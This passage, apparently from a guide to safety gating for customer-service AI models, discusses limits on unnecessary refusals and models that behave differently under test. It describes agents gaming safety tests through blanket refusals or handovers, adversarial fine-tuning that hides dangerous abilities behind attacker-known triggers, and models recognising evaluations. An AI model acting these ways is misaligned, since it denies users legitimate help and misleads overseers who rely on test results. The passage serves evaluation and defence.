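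Song sets a separate limit on "avoidable abstentions", which are unnecessary refusals or handovers to a person. Without this limit, an agent could pass its safety tests by referring every case to staff. In Song's invented example, a company edits the instructions of an agent that approves product reviews. Avoidable abstentions fall from 10 of 20 cases to 3, and the overall score rises from 91.0% to 93.5%. But the agent also approves three reviews containing personal data, so the gate blocks the change. A second edit reduces avoidable abstentions to 2 without approving any reviews that contain personal data.

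The two limits can conflict when neither model meets both. Excessive refusals usually do less harm per case, but there may be far more of them, and in a medical or crisis service a refusal can be dangerous. The gate's owner has to set both limits with the product's users in mind.

### Models that behave differently under test

All of these tests rely on the candidate responding to a test prompt as it would to a customer's message. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes how an attacker can deliberately prevent this by supplying training data that looks harmless. The fine-tuned model can then behave well under evaluation and reveal dangerous abilities only under conditions the attacker knows. More trials or a better judge wouldn't help if those conditions never appear in the test. A clean safety result is therefore much weaker evidence when the training data comes from an unknown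 source than when it comes from a company's own support conversations.

A model might also recognise a test without anyone having planned it. OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Safety prompts are often easy to spot because each is a single blunt request, whereas a customer's message might follow several others about an order.

A team can check whether this matters by testing each harmful request both on its own and inside a realistic support conversation. Suppose the candidate gives harmful answers to 3 of 300 standalone requests but to 15 of the same 300 inside conversations. The longer conversation may have interfered with the model's refusals, or the model may have refused more of the standalone requests because they looked like tests. Either way, the gate should use the higher figure, because the conversations are more like what customers will send.

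The team can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test, but some providers hide that reasoning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* notes that hidden reasoning can't be audited. Even when the reasoning is visible, the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

A company can also run the candidate on copies of live requests without showing customers its answers. This avoids artificial wording, but harmful requests may be rare. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful request, a company with 50,000 conversations a month would collect only about 50 examples a month. These are a useful addition to the fixed safety suite but too few to replace it. The company also needs permission to use the conversations, and must cut the candidate off from any tool that could change a real order.
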